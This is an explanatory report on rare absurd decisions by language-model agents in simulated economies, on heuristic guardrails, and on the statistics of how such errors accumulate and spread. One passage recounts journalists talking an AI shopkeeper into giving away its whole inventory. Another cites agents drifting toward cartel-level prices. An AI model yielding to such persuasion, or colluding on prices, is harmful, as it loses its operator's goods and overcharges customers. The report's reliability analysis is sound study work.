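# Extreme decisions by language-model agents in long runs, and the simple rules used to contain them

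## What an aberrant decision is, with a simulated city as the example

A language model is a program that continues a text piece by piece, following patterns it learned from a very large body of writing. Most people know language models as chatbots, but developers also use them to make repeated decisions, such as what a shop charges, how much stock it orders, or how much of a household's income goes into savings. A model used this way is an *agent*. It reads the current situation, outputs an action, and reads the result before acting again. Each round of this loop is a *step*, and the whole sequence is a *run*. Runs can be long. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) had 100 agents earn wages, run businesses and set prices in a simulated tourist town in Nepal for up to 26 simulated weeks. The agents made 2.44 million decisions across 91 runs.

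Most of what agents do in such runs is unremarkable, but occasionally a firm that charged 1,000 last month sets its price at 1,000,000. An *aberrant decision* is an output far outside what any sensible decision-maker would choose in that situation, even if it is correctly formatted. The definition includes "far" because people who know a market will disagree about where sensible pricing ends, though they would all call a thousandfold jump in a month unreasonable if no news explained it. The usual protection is a *guardrail*, a rule that ordinary code outside the model enforces before an action takes effect. A *heuristic check* is a guardrail based on a rule of thumb, such as a maximum price change, with no proof that it is the right rule.

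### The agent loop

SimCity, which shares its name with a video game, is a simulated city economy described in a paper that Feng and colleagues first posted in October 2025. One of its firms is a school. A sample prompt in the paper shows the school's books for one month, which illustrate how the loop works.

The loop begins with the *state*, which is everything that carries over from one step to the next. In this example, the school charges 1,035.46 for a unit of education, against a city average of 869.00. It holds 24,053.69 in cash, has filled two of its five posts and is two months late on a loan. Ordinary code writes these facts into a *prompt*, the text that the model receives, together with a list of the actions open to the firm and the required answer format. The model then outputs text, which in SimCity must be in JSON, a notation that programs can read, and contain a passage of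 reasoning and a list of actions with their values filled in.

In the next step, *parsing*, code splits the text into named actions and numbers, and fails if the text breaks the rules of the notation. If the developers have written a *check*, it then compares each action with their rules. An action that passes goes on to *execution*. The school's price changes, customers decide whether to buy, and the simulation reaches a *new state*, which supplies the next month's prompt.

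At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word, part of a word or a few digits), and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same state can therefore lead to different actions on two tries. A price is a short string of tokens, and one extra group of three zeros makes it a thousand times larger but still a valid number. Feng and colleagues ran their models with the default sampling settings.

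### What SimCity contains

SimCity has up to 1,000 households, a changing population of firms, a government and a central bank. Its 44 types of goods correspond to industries in OECD statistics. Each step represents a month and has four stages. In the first, firms produce goods and everyone trades. In the second, firms pay dividends while the government collects taxes and pays out welfare. In the third, new firms open, bankrupt ones close and the population grows. Language models are used only in the fourth stage, revision, when the agents review their position and choose their actions. A price that a firm sets in revision therefore takes effect directly in the next month's trading.

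A standard run lasts 180 steps. The city fills up with households during the first 36, and the population stays fixed for the remaining 144, which cover twelve simulated years. gpt-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, made the everyday decisions, while a version of gpt-4 that can read images chose where on the map to put new firms.

Feng and colleagues checked such a city for regularities that economists find in real ones, and found the ones they looked for. Households bought less of a good when its price rose. The share of income spent on food fell as incomes rose. Inflation and unemployment moved in opposite directions. These patterns held in three runs with different random seeds, and the relationships stayed the same when the researchers switched the reasoning to gpt-5. In another test, they halved the prices of 7 randomly chosen goods at the start of year 15, and in a separate simulation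 they raised them. Prices moved back towards their long-run levels over the following six years. This is reassuring about moderate shocks, but it is little evidence of how the city would handle an error a thousand times larger, which could empty a household's account or bankrupt a firm before any correction arrived.

### A price tool with no range, and a warning

A firm in SimCity changes a price by calling a function, `adjust_price(name, new_price)`. Under the function's description in the prompt, a firm with a surplus may lower the price to sell more, and a firm may raise it when the market is short. The description gives no minimum, maximum or limit on the size of a change. The prompt does give a range for some other actions, such as 0 to 1 for a household's investment rate. One sample reply, for a construction firm, contains seven actions, five of which include an amount of money that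 the model had to write out digit by digit.

Leaving the range open may have been reasonable, because whether a price is absurd depends on the state of the simulation. Every good in SimCity starts at a price of 50. In one sample prompt, food and beverages have reached 3,093.16, about 62 times the starting price, and in another, mining products stand at 2.25. Both appear as ordinary market prices. A limit of 1,000 built into the tool at the outset would have blocked normal trading later on.

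In their limitations section, Feng and colleagues warn that a model may make "highly aberrant or unexpected decisions", such as a price change of several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). They write that the chance of this is small in any single decision but no longer negligible over hundreds of iterations. They say they applied "simple heuristic-based checks" to prevent it.

The paper does not give the rules. Its appendix mentions only that the framework executes the model's actions "after a verification", and the authors promised to release their code later. They report no run without the checks and no count of the actions they stopped. The warning is best read as testimony from people who built such a system and watched it run. It is good evidence that the problem exists, but it doesn't show how often the problem occurs. The well-behaved curves in the paper describe the models and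 the checks together, so nobody can tell from them how the models would have done alone.

The paper does spell out one damping rule, for the central bank. A standard formula, the Taylor rule, proposes an interest rate from the condition of the economy, and the bank then moves only part of the way towards it:

r(t) = 0.8 × r(t − 1) + 0.2 × r̂(t)

Here r(t) is the rate the bank sets and r̂(t) is the rate the formula proposes. If the proposed rate jumps by ten percentage points, the actual rate moves by two that month. Feng and colleagues introduced this smoothing because interest rates otherwise swung implausibly after small shocks. They describe no similar smoothing for prices.

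### Four kinds of bad output

An agent can get a price wrong in very different ways, which need different remedies. The school sold 99.5% of its output over the past year, and the city is short about 29 units of education, so a modest price increase, say to 1,100, would be reasonable.

| Kind | Example | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed | `adjust_price('Education', )` | The parser, because the price is missing |
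| Impossible | `adjust_price('Education', -1100)` | The rules of the simulated world, if someone has written them down |
| Possible but absurd | `adjust_price('Education', 1100000)` | Only a guardrail |
| Plausible but wrong | `adjust_price('Education', 700)` | Usually nothing |

Malformed output is the easiest to notice. *When Agents Fail* (2026), a study of bugs in agent software, describes it as a response that lacks required keys or departs from the expected format, so that the parser fails. How common it is depends heavily on the model and the software that runs it. In the simulated town, Regmi and colleagues at first got malformed output from 24.0% of calls to one model, gpt-oss-20b. Doubling the permitted length of its answers reduced the rate to 6.0%, and further repairs to the set-up reduced it to 0.86%. A second model, Qwen3.8-27B, had a rate of 0.00% over 4.1 million calls. An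 early trial with only three tools and no sampling randomness had a 100% success rate, so it did not reveal the fault.

This kind of failure is becoming less common in strong models. On *AgentEscapeBench* (2026), a test of tool use in unfamiliar tasks, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 averaged 0.0 wrongly formatted calls per task at every level of difficulty. They still left out required values, between 0.3 and 1.1 times per task at the hardest level. *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026) concludes more generally that the main difficulty has moved from syntax to meaning. This is only partly good news for anyone who runs a pricing agent, because a syntax error is easier to detect than a correctly formatted call with the wrong meaning.

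Impossible actions are well formed but cannot be carried out in the simulated world. *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (2025) reports an experiment in which agents cooperate to move objects between bins. Typical impossible actions were taking an object from a bin that did not contain it and reaching for a bin out of range. Scripts could label all these errors from the logs without human judgement, because the constraints were known in advance. A script can label a negative price or a sale of out-of-stock goods in the same way.

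No such script exists for the absurd price. The figure 1,100,000 is a positive number, the school does sell education, and the documentation of `adjust_price` gives no range. *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (2025), which classifies the ways models fill in values wrongly, separates a "specification mismatch", where a value conflicts with the tool's documentation, from a "task deviation", where it conflicts with what the task requires. Without a documented range, even a millionfold increase can only be a task deviation. Somebody has to decide how large a change is too large before code can enforce a limit.

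Plausible but wrong values are probably the most common errors that get past a parser, though the studies here do not count them separately. Most models in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), a study of errors in tool calls, consistently produced incorrect values. Missing information is one cause. According to the review *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), models given unclear user instructions in one experiment tended to invent a plausible value when a required one was missing, instead of asking for it.

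Regmi and colleagues compared a low rate of tourist arrivals in the simulated town with one twelve times as high. Business revenue rose 4.62-fold between the two, yet agents repriced only about 0.3% of the 3,981 items on the town's menus. In a textbook economy, prices would have risen. Inspecting single decisions would not have revealed this, because leaving a price alone for another hour is never strange. The researchers decline to call the agents irrational, partly because the simulation's design made menus slow to change.

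Published taxonomies often group absurd values with merely wrong ones. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), for example, has a single category for calls in which the tool and format are correct but the value is wrong in meaning. That is reasonable when a task has one right answer, such as a date. For prices, the size of the error matters because a numerical limit can catch a price of 1,100,000 but not one of 700.

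The border between the two is not sharp. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, reports that an investor's shopping agent bought 72 eggs, in four cartons of 18, when eggs were not on the list. The agent could not explain why. The same order might be routine for a café, but it is odd for one household, and it is small enough that many spending limits would allow it.

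In the rest of this report, "aberrant decision" mainly means an output that is possible but absurd. The term also covers impossible values, such as a negative price, but not a price of 700, no matter how much money it loses.

### Drift and manipulation

An aberrant decision happens in one step, whereas *drift* reaches an absurd value slowly, through steps that each look acceptable. Suppose the school raises its price by 5% every month. Over the 144 months of SimCity's fixed-population phase, the price grows by a factor of 1.05 to the power of 144, or about 1,125, which is the same thousandfold error.

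Real agents show sustained movement in one direction, though not always to absurd levels. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which firms run by GPT-4 moved towards prices above the competitive level, and came close to cartel prices once they could communicate. Such prices are bad for customers but sensible for the firms, so this counts as drift more because the prices kept moving one way than because of the level they reached. In the simulated marketplace of *Agent Bazaar* (2026), by contrast, firms undercut one another until the market collapsed, and the size of the model did not predict how well it behaved.

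In *manipulation*, someone persuades the model to make the bad decision. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes how Wall Street Journal journalists talked an AI shopkeeper into giving away its entire inventory, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. A price of zero looks the same in the log whether the model produced it by chance or a customer argued for it, and a minimum price would block both. The two differ in how often to expect them, because spontaneous errors occur at some rate that a developer can try to measure, whereas a customer who has found a way to get free goods will use it again.

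## Estimating how often a rare error will occur in a run

A little probability turns Feng and colleagues' warning about long runs into a number, provided someone supplies an error rate. Let p be the chance that a single decision is aberrant, and N the number of decisions in the run. Each decision is fine with probability 1 − p. If the decisions are independent, so that an error in one makes an error in another neither more nor less likely, all N are fine with probability (1 − p)^N. Therefore

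P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If an agent makes N decisions in a run, each with an independent probability p of error, the expected number of errors (the average over many identical runs) is Np. When p is small, the chance of at least one error is very close to 1 − e^(−Np), so a model with half the error rate that makes twice as many decisions has about the same chance of making an error.

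If one firm sets a price every month for 180 months, and each decision has a probability p = 0.001 of being an error, the expected number of errors is 0.18. The chance of at least one is 16.5%, so a developer who did a single run would probably see nothing wrong.

If a simulated city makes 1,000 decisions per step over the 144 steps of SimCity's fixed-population phase, the run contains 144,000 decisions. With an error probability of p = 0.00001 per decision, the expected number of errors is 1.44, and the chance of at least one is 76%. An error is more likely here than in the firm example because the run contains 800 times as many decisions, while the model is only 100 times more reliable.

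The formula also works backwards. For a 95% chance of a clean run of that size, (1 − p)^144,000 must equal 0.95, which gives a p of about 3.6 in ten million. Solving for the number of decisions instead gives the longest run that stays clean with probability s:

N = ln(s) / ln(1 − p)

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses an equivalent formula to argue that small gains in accuracy per step make much longer tasks possible. With an error probability of p = 0.00001 per decision, the chance of having made no errors stays at or above 95% for 5,129 decisions, or just over five months of the city's life.

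### How many clean trials it takes

If a developer tests n decisions and finds no error, the probability of an error per decision, p, may still be above zero. The result only rules out values of p large enough to make an error-free test unlikely. If "unlikely" means a probability below 5%, the largest p not ruled out solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this result the *rule of three*. After n trials without an error, p is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

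Three hundred trials without an error rule out error rates above 1% with 95% confidence, but a 1% rate would still produce about 1,440 errors in a run of 144,000 decisions. Showing directly that the error rate is below 3.6 in ten million takes about 8.4 million trials without an error.

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, make the same point on a smaller scale: zero events in 200 repetitions are still compatible with a rate of 0.018. (Their limit is slightly above 3/200 because they use a two-sided interval, which replaces the 3 with about 3.7.)

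The simulation of a town in Nepal made 4.1 million calls to one model, which is fairly close to the number needed, and 0.00% of the outputs were malformed. If none were malformed, the rule of three puts the rate below about seven in ten million, which is still twice the target. But 0.00% is rounded, and 200 malformed outputs would round to it as well. The figure also covers only output that a parser would reject anyway, so it is little help in estimating how often absurd prices occur.

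The developer can also count whole runs. If 59 consecutive runs are clean, the developer can be 95% confident that at least 95% of runs will be clean, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. This takes about as many decisions as before, but it only requires the runs to be independent of one another, not the decisions within each run.

Either count starts again when the system changes. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) advises developers to retest whatever a new prompt, model or tool affects, because evidence from the old configuration may no longer hold.

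### When errors come in bursts

Assuming that errors are independent simplifies the calculation, but the assumption is usually wrong. Suppose the city's errors come in bursts of ten, perhaps because a firm that gets its units wrong repeats the mistake for ten months. If p is still 0.00001 on average, the expected number of errors is still 1.44, because averages add up whether or not the errors are related. But the expected number of bursts is only 0.144, so the chance of at least one error falls from 76% to about 13%. Runs that do have errors have nearly 11 on average, instead of about 2.

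Whether bursts are better than independent errors depends on how much damage one error does. If a single absurd price ruins a run, bursts mean fewer ruined runs. If the economy can recover from one but not ten, bursts may be worse. Bursts also make testing less reliable, because ten clean runs in a row would happen 24% of the time, compared with about one time in two million if errors were independent.

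The variance of the error count per run, divided by its mean, roughly measures how much errors cluster. The ratio is about 1 for rare, independent errors and about 10 when errors come in bursts of ten. Pan and colleagues calculated a similar ratio for self-driving cars on test in California, using monthly counts of exits from autonomous mode. Waymo's ratio was 2.03, so they multiplied the standard error by the square root of that, about 1.4. With the larger standard error, the apparent fall in Waymo's exit rate was no longer distinguishable from zero.

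There is also an exact formula that doesn't need independence. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, write the chance of getting through N steps without a failure as

S(N) = (1 − λ₁) × (1 − λ₂) × … × (1 − λ_N)

where λ_t is the chance that the first failure happens at step t, given none before it. Applied to aberrant decisions, this means that the chance of a clean run depends only on how the model behaves while its record is clean. Errors provoked by earlier errors add to the total, but not to the number of runs affected. The way a developer estimates p therefore matters. Dividing all the errors in a set of long runs by all the decisions gives a p that overstates how many runs will be affected. Testing isolated prompts with clean histories should do better on that count, but will understate the total number of errors.

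### Why errors cluster

Agents that run the same model have the same weaknesses, but this only partly explains why they fail together. Bhardwaj and colleagues studied 18,000 missions in which one agent handed its work to another. When both agents ran the same model, both failed on 90% of the missions where either did. When they ran models from two different vendors, the figure was 79%. Each agent in the mixed pairs failed on a little over a third of missions, so if their failures were independent, both would have failed on only about 23% of the missions where either did. Some of the overlap in mixed pairs presumably comes from the handoff, since the second agent has to work with whatever the first one produced.

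In the same data, however, failures were nearly independent from one mission to the next, with a correlation of at most 0.055. Failures may not cluster over time when each task starts afresh, so it is worth checking the log for clustering rather than assuming it.

A prompt shared across runs can affect the error rate as much as a shared model can. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Haiku 5.5 trade in a simulated market, with and without a one-sentence reminder about proper conduct. In the market-making task, 4 of 360 sessions without the reminder had at least one reply that the parser could not read, compared with 45 of 360 with it. Testing only without the reminder would have underestimated the rate with it by a factor of about 11.

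Similar states produce similar errors. In *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which tested models on hazard codes for seven substances, every failure by Gemini 2.5 Flash involved the same substance. A model running a firm in a calm market reads almost the same prompt every month, so a state that causes an error once may well cause it again, though not necessarily every time. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran each task five times on 15 models, with sampling randomness switched off where the model allowed it. Agents that could solve a task still often failed to do so consistently.

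The remaining cause is the model's own earlier outputs, which the prompt at each step may include. Sinha and colleagues tested what happens when those outputs contain mistakes. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then supplied one word per turn and asked for a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even for the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns.

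The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. Very large models had almost no trouble with a long history of correct answers, but their accuracy still fell when the history contained errors. A plausible explanation is that these models learned to continue text in the style of what came before, so a history full of mistakes makes further mistakes more likely.

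Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. That result doesn't extend to all reasoning models. *Contextual Drag* (2026) compares several models' accuracy on competition mathematics with and without what it calls an "external error signal" in the prompt. With the signal, GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American contest, fell from 66.2% to 25.0%, while Nemotron-32B's fell only from 83.8% to 76.9%. Estimating the effect on a given agent therefore requires testing that agent.

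Outside such experiments, cause and effect are harder to separate. Wang and colleagues cite a coding agent based on GPT-4 whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Difficult files could explain both the first failure and the later ones. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) addresses this objection using a text-based household simulation. Runs were resumed from the same situation with the same number of actions left, so that only the recorded history differed, and past errors still reduced success.

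If one error makes others more likely, a run's chance of success depends on how quickly the agent recovers. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which, at each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing permanently. Without recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% survive. They chose these numbers for illustration, but real agents also succeeded more often when they recovered fully. Among 727 runs with errors in *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents completed the task in 60.0% of those where they recovered from every error, 18.0% of those where they recovered from only some, and 20.6% of those where they recovered from none. The runs with full recovery may have done better partly because their tasks were easier.

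### A million steps without an error

A model does not have to be almost perfect to complete a very long run without errors. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports an error-free run with gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that got roughly one move in a thousand wrong. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs, which takes 1,048,575 moves with 20 disks. At one error per thousand moves, a single attempt would contain about a thousand mistakes.

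They made a separate call to the model for every move and showed it only the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position. For each move they collected several replies and accepted an answer once it was k votes ahead of any other, with k = 3. If the model is wrong with probability p and all wrong votes go to the same alternative, the vote picks the right move with probability

1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^k)

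With p = 0.001 and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, and the chance of any mistake in the whole puzzle is about 0.1%. Voting takes at least three calls per move.

This calculation assumes that replies to the same prompt go wrong independently. Over the full million positions, the first two votes were both wrong far more often than the one or two times that independence predicts, at least when the researchers accepted very long replies and repaired badly formatted ones. One move took 18 votes to settle. A preliminary test on 10,000 positions had not revealed the problem, since no position produced an error in both of two attempts. If the model is wrong more often than right on a position, extra votes make the wrong answer more likely to win.

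Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, and badly formatted replies also tended to come after confused reasoning. The final system discarded both kinds and asked again, which reduced the number of double errors.

Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting helped only marginally in their running-total task. This is compatible with Meyerson and colleagues' result if the votes in the running-total task were all based on the same history, which contained errors that sampling again could not remove. Meyerson and colleagues had left the history out, and Sinha and colleagues also got longer correct runs when they showed the model only its most recent turns. Voting among different models can also help, but this depends partly on luck. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, a vote among three replicas hid 36 of the 37 failures by a single replica, largely because two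 of the models failed on different substances. According to the paper, the probability of that happening by chance was 4/7.

A pricing agent cannot copy the voting scheme directly. The puzzle has one correct move at each point, but two sensible replies might price the school's lessons at 1,090 and 1,100, and the scheme would count them as a disagreement. The agent can more easily copy the practice of discarding suspect replies. If a reply is malformed or far longer than usual, its price is less trustworthy, and asking again may be better than repairing the format and keeping the price.

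### Rates that researchers have measured

These calculations need a value for p, but published error rates measure different things. Nandi and colleagues found at least one unparseable reply in 98 of 1,440 sessions with Claude Haiku 5.5 (6.8%) and in 20 of 240 with Claude Sonnet 5.5 (8.3%). These rates are per session, and each session had about 12 replies. Haiku's rate per reply could therefore be anywhere from about 0.57%, if each affected session had one bad reply, to 6.8%, if every reply in those sessions was bad. The number of affected sessions isn't enough to narrow this range.

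*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) reports that two older models, Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528, broke basic ordering rules in more than 25% of cases in a supply-chain game. If a case is a single order, even a short run will probably include a violation, but if it is a whole game, the rate per order is much lower.

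Stronger models make fewer errors on simple steps. Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-5 could add up 2,176 dictionary values in one turn and be right at least 80% of the time, which corresponds to about one error in 10,000 additions if the errors are independent. A wrong sum can be off by 1 or by a million. If one in ten errors were absurd, p would be 0.00001, and the city's chance of trouble would be 76%. If only one in a thousand were absurd, the chance would be 1.4%.

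Using a newer model may not be enough to prevent rare errors. Rabanser and colleagues found only small improvements in overall reliability over 24 months of releases, although the latest models broke far fewer rules. In their customer-service test, the most common violation across all models was a wrong charge or refund. The most direct estimate of how often a particular system proposes an absurd price is the share of proposed prices in its own log that fall outside a stated range, with a separate count of the runs in which they occurred.

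## How one bad decision spreads through later steps

The damage from an aberrant decision depends on what happens to it in the steps that follow. A simple way to follow it is to track the *deviation*, d, which is the gap between a value, such as a price, and what that value would have been without the error. If the same fraction of the gap carries over at every step, then

d(t + 1) = a × d(t)

and after n steps the gap is a^n times its original size. With a = 0.8, about 11% of it remains after ten steps. With a = 1, all of it remains. With a = 1.1, it has grown 2.6 times, and it keeps doubling about every seven steps.

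An error eventually fades if a, the fraction of it that remains after each month, is between 0 and 1, but a large error still takes a long time. Suppose a is 0.8 and the normal price is 50. If the price jumps to 75, it returns to within 5 of normal after 8 months. If it jumps to 50,000, this takes 42 months, almost a quarter of a standard SimCity run.

Small errors accumulate by the same rule. If every step adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation of the accumulated error levels off at about 1.7 when a = 0.8. After 25 steps, it reaches 5 when a = 1 and about 23.5 when a = 1.1. Runs that start identically can therefore end far apart even if none of them contains an absurd decision.

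### What damps an error and what amplifies it

The value of a depends largely on how the system uses earlier values. For an agent's own pricing mistakes, a is close to 0 if the agent recalculates its price from scratch each month using costs and sales, and close to 1 if it adjusts last month's price by a few per cent, because the mistake becomes the new starting point.

Smoothing makes an error smaller but also makes it last longer. Suppose one bad reading raises the proposed interest rate in SimCity by ten percentage points for a single period. Under the central bank's smoothing rule, the actual rate is 2 points too high, then 1.6, then 1.28, and so on, and these excesses eventually add up to the original ten. Smoothing is usually still worthwhile, because an economy can absorb a small error for years more easily than a large one for a month.

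Some effects don't fade at all. A SimCity firm goes bankrupt if it has had no income for a year and its assets cannot cover its overdue debts. The school from the earlier example is late on a loan of 51,443.30, more than twice its cash. It would lose some customers if its price were slightly high, and all of them at a price of 1,100,000. If it kept that price for a year it could close, and correcting the price afterwards would not reopen it. This is also why a single value of a is only an approximation. A system that recovers from small errors may not recover from errors above a certain size.

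An error grows when the reaction to it is larger than the error itself. Delay makes this more likely, because a decision-maker who hasn't yet seen the result of the first reaction may react again. Copying has a similar effect if each seller responds to a rival's price increase with a larger one.

### One wrong price among 44 goods

Suppose all 44 goods in a city like SimCity cost 50, the starting price there, and one firm mistakenly sets its price to 50,000. The simple average price rises from 50 to (43 × 50 + 50,000) / 44, or about 1,185, while the median stays at 50. Anyone who uses the average to measure the cost of living will conclude that prices have risen almost 24-fold, although 43 of them haven't changed.

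SimCity's household prompts list the price of each good and the percentage change in that price. Households plan their spending as shares of income, which limits the damage from a mispriced good. If the price is a thousand times too high, a household that spends 5% of an income of 1,000 on the good still spends 50, but gets a thousandth of a unit instead of one. A household that had to buy a fixed quantity would pay a thousand times more.

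The percentage changes cause a longer-lasting problem. SimCity calculates them against the average price over the past 12 months, and the prompt suggests that households adjust their demand to them. If the firm corrects its price after one month, the 12-month average is still (11 × 50 + 50,000) / 12, or about 4,213, so the normal price of 50 appears as a 98.8% fall. Households could keep seeing this apparent discount for a year.

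Firms that use the good as an input may raise their own prices to cover the cost, which spreads the error to other goods. The investment pool, which uses households' savings to open new firms, also uses average prices. A new firm costs 50,000 to build, so one sale at the mistaken price would seem to pay for it. If the pool built one, the building would remain in the city after the price was corrected.

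The central bank works from the *GDP deflator*, which is the value of the economy's output at current prices divided by its value at base-year prices. Goods count in this index according to how much of them people buy. Suppose each good normally sells 100 units a month, and leave out investment and government spending. The deflator then depends on how buyers respond to the price of 50,000:

| Response of buyers | Units sold | Value at current prices | Value at base prices | Deflator |
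|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody buys | 0 | 215,000 | 215,000 | 1.00 |
| They spend the same money as before | 0.1 | 220,000 | 215,005 | 1.02 |
| They buy one unit | 1 | 265,000 | 215,050 | 1.23 |
| They buy as much as before | 100 | 5,215,000 | 220,000 | 23.70 |

If nobody buys at the absurd price, the index doesn't change. But a single sale produces apparent inflation of 23%, followed by apparent deflation of 19% once the price is back to normal. The bank sets its rate only in the first month of each year, so it may miss a brief spike or happen to act on one. Weighting the index by sales therefore protects well against absurd prices that drive customers away, but poorly against those that an automated buyer accepts.

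SimCity's deliberate price shocks were far milder than the single wrong price above, and prices slowly recovered from them. If every good cost 50, halving seven of the 44 prices would lower the simple average by 8%, to about 46, whereas the wrong price raises it by about 2,270%. Feng and colleagues attribute the recovery to the shock happening only once and leaving the economy's fundamentals unchanged. They also tried various starting prices, and prices always settled within a few steps.

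This evidence suggests that *a* is below 1 for moderate errors. But recovery may have been easier in this experiment because the researchers imposed the new prices, so no firm had reasoned its way to them. An agent that sets an absurd price itself usually writes down a reason for it.

### Four agents in a supply chain

The best measurements of amplification between language-model agents come from the Beer Game, a supply-chain exercise from the 1960s. The chain runs from a retailer through a wholesaler and a distributor to a factory. Each week, the first three decide how many cases of beer to order from the next firm up, and the factory decides how many to produce. Only the retailer sees customer demand, and the players cannot talk to one another. Each case in stock costs a firm 0.50 a week, and each case it owes but cannot deliver costs 1.00. In Long and colleagues' sample prompt, an order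 takes one week to reach the supplier and the goods take two more weeks to arrive.

The delivery delay gives a firm several chances to make the same mistake. Suppose the wholesaler is 30 cases short and orders 30. Nothing can arrive for three weeks, so it sees the same shortage in each of the next two weeks. If it ignores the beer already on its way, it orders 30 more each time and ends up with 90 cases to cover a shortage of 30. The distributor faces three large orders and may respond in the same way. Long and colleagues found that off-the-shelf models overreacted to backlogs and neglected goods in transit, the two habits behind this over-ordering.

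The researchers gave each of the four roles to a separate agent and had the agents play a 25-week game 30 times per model. The prompts and customer demand were the same every time, so a consistent decision-maker would have placed similar orders in every run. The *coefficient of variation*, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, measures how far the total costs differed:

| Model | Mean cost | Worst run | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
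|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 1,772 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 2,103 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 406 | 26% |

(The paper's text gives the range as 26% to 45%, but 2,103 divided by 4,026 is 52%.) The worst runs cost roughly twice the average, so a company that tried GPT-5 mini once and paid 3,000 could easily pay 8,000 the next time without changing anything.

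Human players' results also varied widely. Six student teams that played for 25 weeks had costs between 1,582.50 and 14,755, and the researchers excluded a seventh team, with costs of 79,878.50, as an anomaly. But each team was made up of different people, while the agents all used the same model and instructions.

Economists have long known that orders swing more widely the further up a supply chain one looks, which they call the *bullwhip effect*. It concerns how much a firm's orders vary from week to week within one game. Long and colleagues define *agent bullwhip* as the growth of differences between identical runs. They take the orders that firm k placed in week t in all 30 runs, calculate the variance, and compare it in two directions. Across firms, the ratio is

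Ψ(k, t) = variance of firm k's orders in week t / variance of firm k − 1's orders in week t

where firm k − 1 is the customer of firm k. Over time, it is

Φ(k, t) = variance of firm k's orders in week t + 1 / variance of firm k's orders in week t

A value above 1 means that the differences are growing. For example, if the standard deviation across runs in week 15 is 2 cases for the retailer's orders and 4 cases for the wholesaler's, then Ψ for the wholesaler is 4² / 2² = 4.

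The researchers plotted the orders of Qwen-3 4B, the steadiest of the three models. In week 15, the retailer's orders barely differed between runs, but the differences were larger at each firm further up the chain. The distributor's orders also differed more between runs as the weeks passed. These differences still grew when each order was chosen by majority vote among 10 or even 100 samples.

In another experiment, customers wanted exactly 4 cases every week. Orders still differed between runs, modestly near the retailer and more strongly upstream and later in the game. Demand was also identical across runs in the main experiment, so the agents caused the differences there too. The constant-demand experiment shows that the agents can create a disturbance without any change in demand, as well as amplify one.

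A simplified model in the paper's appendix helps explain how an error grows even if every firm follows a sensible rule. Each firm updates its forecast by moving it a fraction λ of the way to the latest order it received, then orders enough to have θ weeks' worth of beer in stock or on order. Take λ = 0.2 and θ = 3, and suppose the retailer orders 10 cases too many. The wholesaler orders 10 to replace them, plus 6 more because its forecast has risen by 2 and it wants three weeks' worth. The distributor turns this extra 16 into 25.6, and the factory turns that into about 41.

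The retailer corrects the mistake the following week by ordering 10 too few, which sends a slightly larger swing up the chain in the opposite direction. The retailer's orders then return to normal, but the error has grown by a factor of 1 + θλ, or 1.6, at each firm above it. The model exaggerates the cuts in orders because it allows negative orders, which real firms cannot place.

For random errors, Long and colleagues prove that in this model the variance that starts at one firm grows at each later firm by a factor of at least

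Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² / (2 − λ)

which is 2.6 with these numbers. They do not suppose that language models follow this ordering rule. But the result suggests that better individual decisions may not be enough, because even a small error at the retailer becomes a larger one at the factory.

Besides capping each agent's spending, one remedy is to give every agent the original figure instead of a neighbour's reaction to it. When the researchers showed all four agents the current customer demand, costs fell by between 7% and 38%, depending on the model. A five-week history with an analysis of volatility cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 69%, but more advanced models did worse with it than with current demand alone.

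### How an error persists in the agent's own record

Restoring a price to normal does not remove the error from the agent's *context*, the text it reads at its next step. The context may include the agent's earlier actions and the reasons it gave for them. Mistakes in this history can cause further mistakes, as the previous section described. In a long run, the agent can also act for weeks on a false belief about the world, even if the world has hardly changed.

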